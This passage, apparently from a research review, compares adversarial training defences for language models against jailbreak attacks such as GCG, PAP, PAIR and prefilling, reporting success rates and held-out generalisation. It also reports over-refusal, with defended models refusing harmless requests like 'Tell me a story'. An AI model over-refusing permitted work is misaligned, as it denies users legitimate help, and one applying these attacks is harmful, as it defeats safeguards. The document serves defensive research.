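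The GCG-trained and PAP-trained models each resisted nearly all attempts using the attack they were trained on, but the other attack still succeeded more than half the time. Because the two attacks use different kinds of prompt, this is clearer evidence that training covered a narrow range of attacks than that its search for attacks was faulty.

MixAT training did not include PAIR, GCG or human jailbreaks, but the resulting models still did well against PAIR and GCG. Their weakest results were against GCG, especially for Llama 3 8B, where GCG succeeded on 22.5% of requests and at least one attack succeeded on 25%. The combination mattered more on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, where at least one attack succeeded on every request after PAP training alone, compared with 7.5% after MixAT.

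Training also worked better when new attacks were generated against the model as it changed, as it had in Thakur and colleagues' retraining experiment on images. With a fixed set of adversarial examples generated from the original model, the rate for any attack rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3.

Individual figures are less dependable than the overall pattern. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 7.5% of requests here, 47.8% in HarmBench and 60% in Xhonneux and colleagues' table (their text gives 40%). The choice of 40 requests alone is unlikely to explain such large differences, so the attack's settings probably differed. All of these defences used open models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 32 billion weights, so the success rates may not apply to current commercial systems.

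### Held-out attacks on smaller text models

Some of the studies that most clearly separate training attacks from test attacks use models that classify or score text. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a spam filter on two ways of altering messages and tested it on seven others. It compared this filter with one given full adversarial training, which helps to isolate the effect of leaving attacks out. The filter trained on two attacks was at most 2.3 points worse on five related attacks, such as deleting or swapping characters. The gap was 4.0 points when the attack reordered the text and 19.8 when it replaced letters with lookalike characters. The study calls this robustness "class-bounded".

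*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds a similar limit in search models and in reward models, which score a language model's answers. Training these models on PGD or on token searches such as GCG did not reliably protect them against attacks that insert extra content. Training on inserted content did, but it usually helped less against word swaps. In reward models, however, it protected against word swaps better than PGD training did.

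### How much of the gain is refusal

A model that refused everything would pass all the tests for harmful answers, so a defence can look robust by refusing too much. Standard knowledge tests can miss this because a model may refuse only when its input includes the chat template, the formatting that marks a conversation. Xhonneux and colleagues note that researchers usually run these tests without the template. With it, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while the original Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral models refused none.

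A model's over-refusal may also not show up on easy harmless prompts. The CAT-trained Zephyr answered 97.5% of the 40 simple prompts but only 50.8% of XSTest. A released Llama 3 model with hidden-layer training answered 63.6% of XSTest, compared with the 99.8% that Sheshadri and colleagues measured on their own harmless requests.

The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it was phrased politely. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this to the harmful training data, which consists mostly of commands, so the model had also overfitted to the wording of its examples. The defence still gave some protection against polite harmful requests, which succeeded 12.5% of the time on R2D2, compared with 52.5% on Zephyr.

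A general increase in refusals probably explains part of MixAT's gain. On Llama 3 8B, the share of harmless XSTest requests answered fell from 98.0% to 40.0%, and a model that refuses so many harmless requests will refuse some harmful ones for the same superficial reasons. But refusals cannot explain the whole pattern. R2D2 answered the fewest harmless requests in the Zephyr table, yet at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of the harmful ones. MixAT was both more helpful and more robust than CAT. On Phi-3, CAPO answered more harmless prompts than CAT and resisted PAIR far better.

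A direct measurement would compare defences that refuse harmless requests at the same rate. *MixAT* comes close by scaling the weight changes from training up and down, which trades robustness against usefulness. At every scale, the MixAT model was about as useful as the CAT model or more useful, and the success rate of attacks against it fell faster as the scale rose. Some of MixAT's advantage over CAT therefore remains after accounting for usefulness.

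Even an appropriate refusal may be shallow. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that always opens with a refusal looks safe in ordinary tests but may be unable to correct itself once an unsafe answer has begun. Prefilling tests this by supplying the unsafe beginning. It had the highest success rate, 6.8%, of the six tests on Sheshadri and colleagues' fully trained Llama 3 model.
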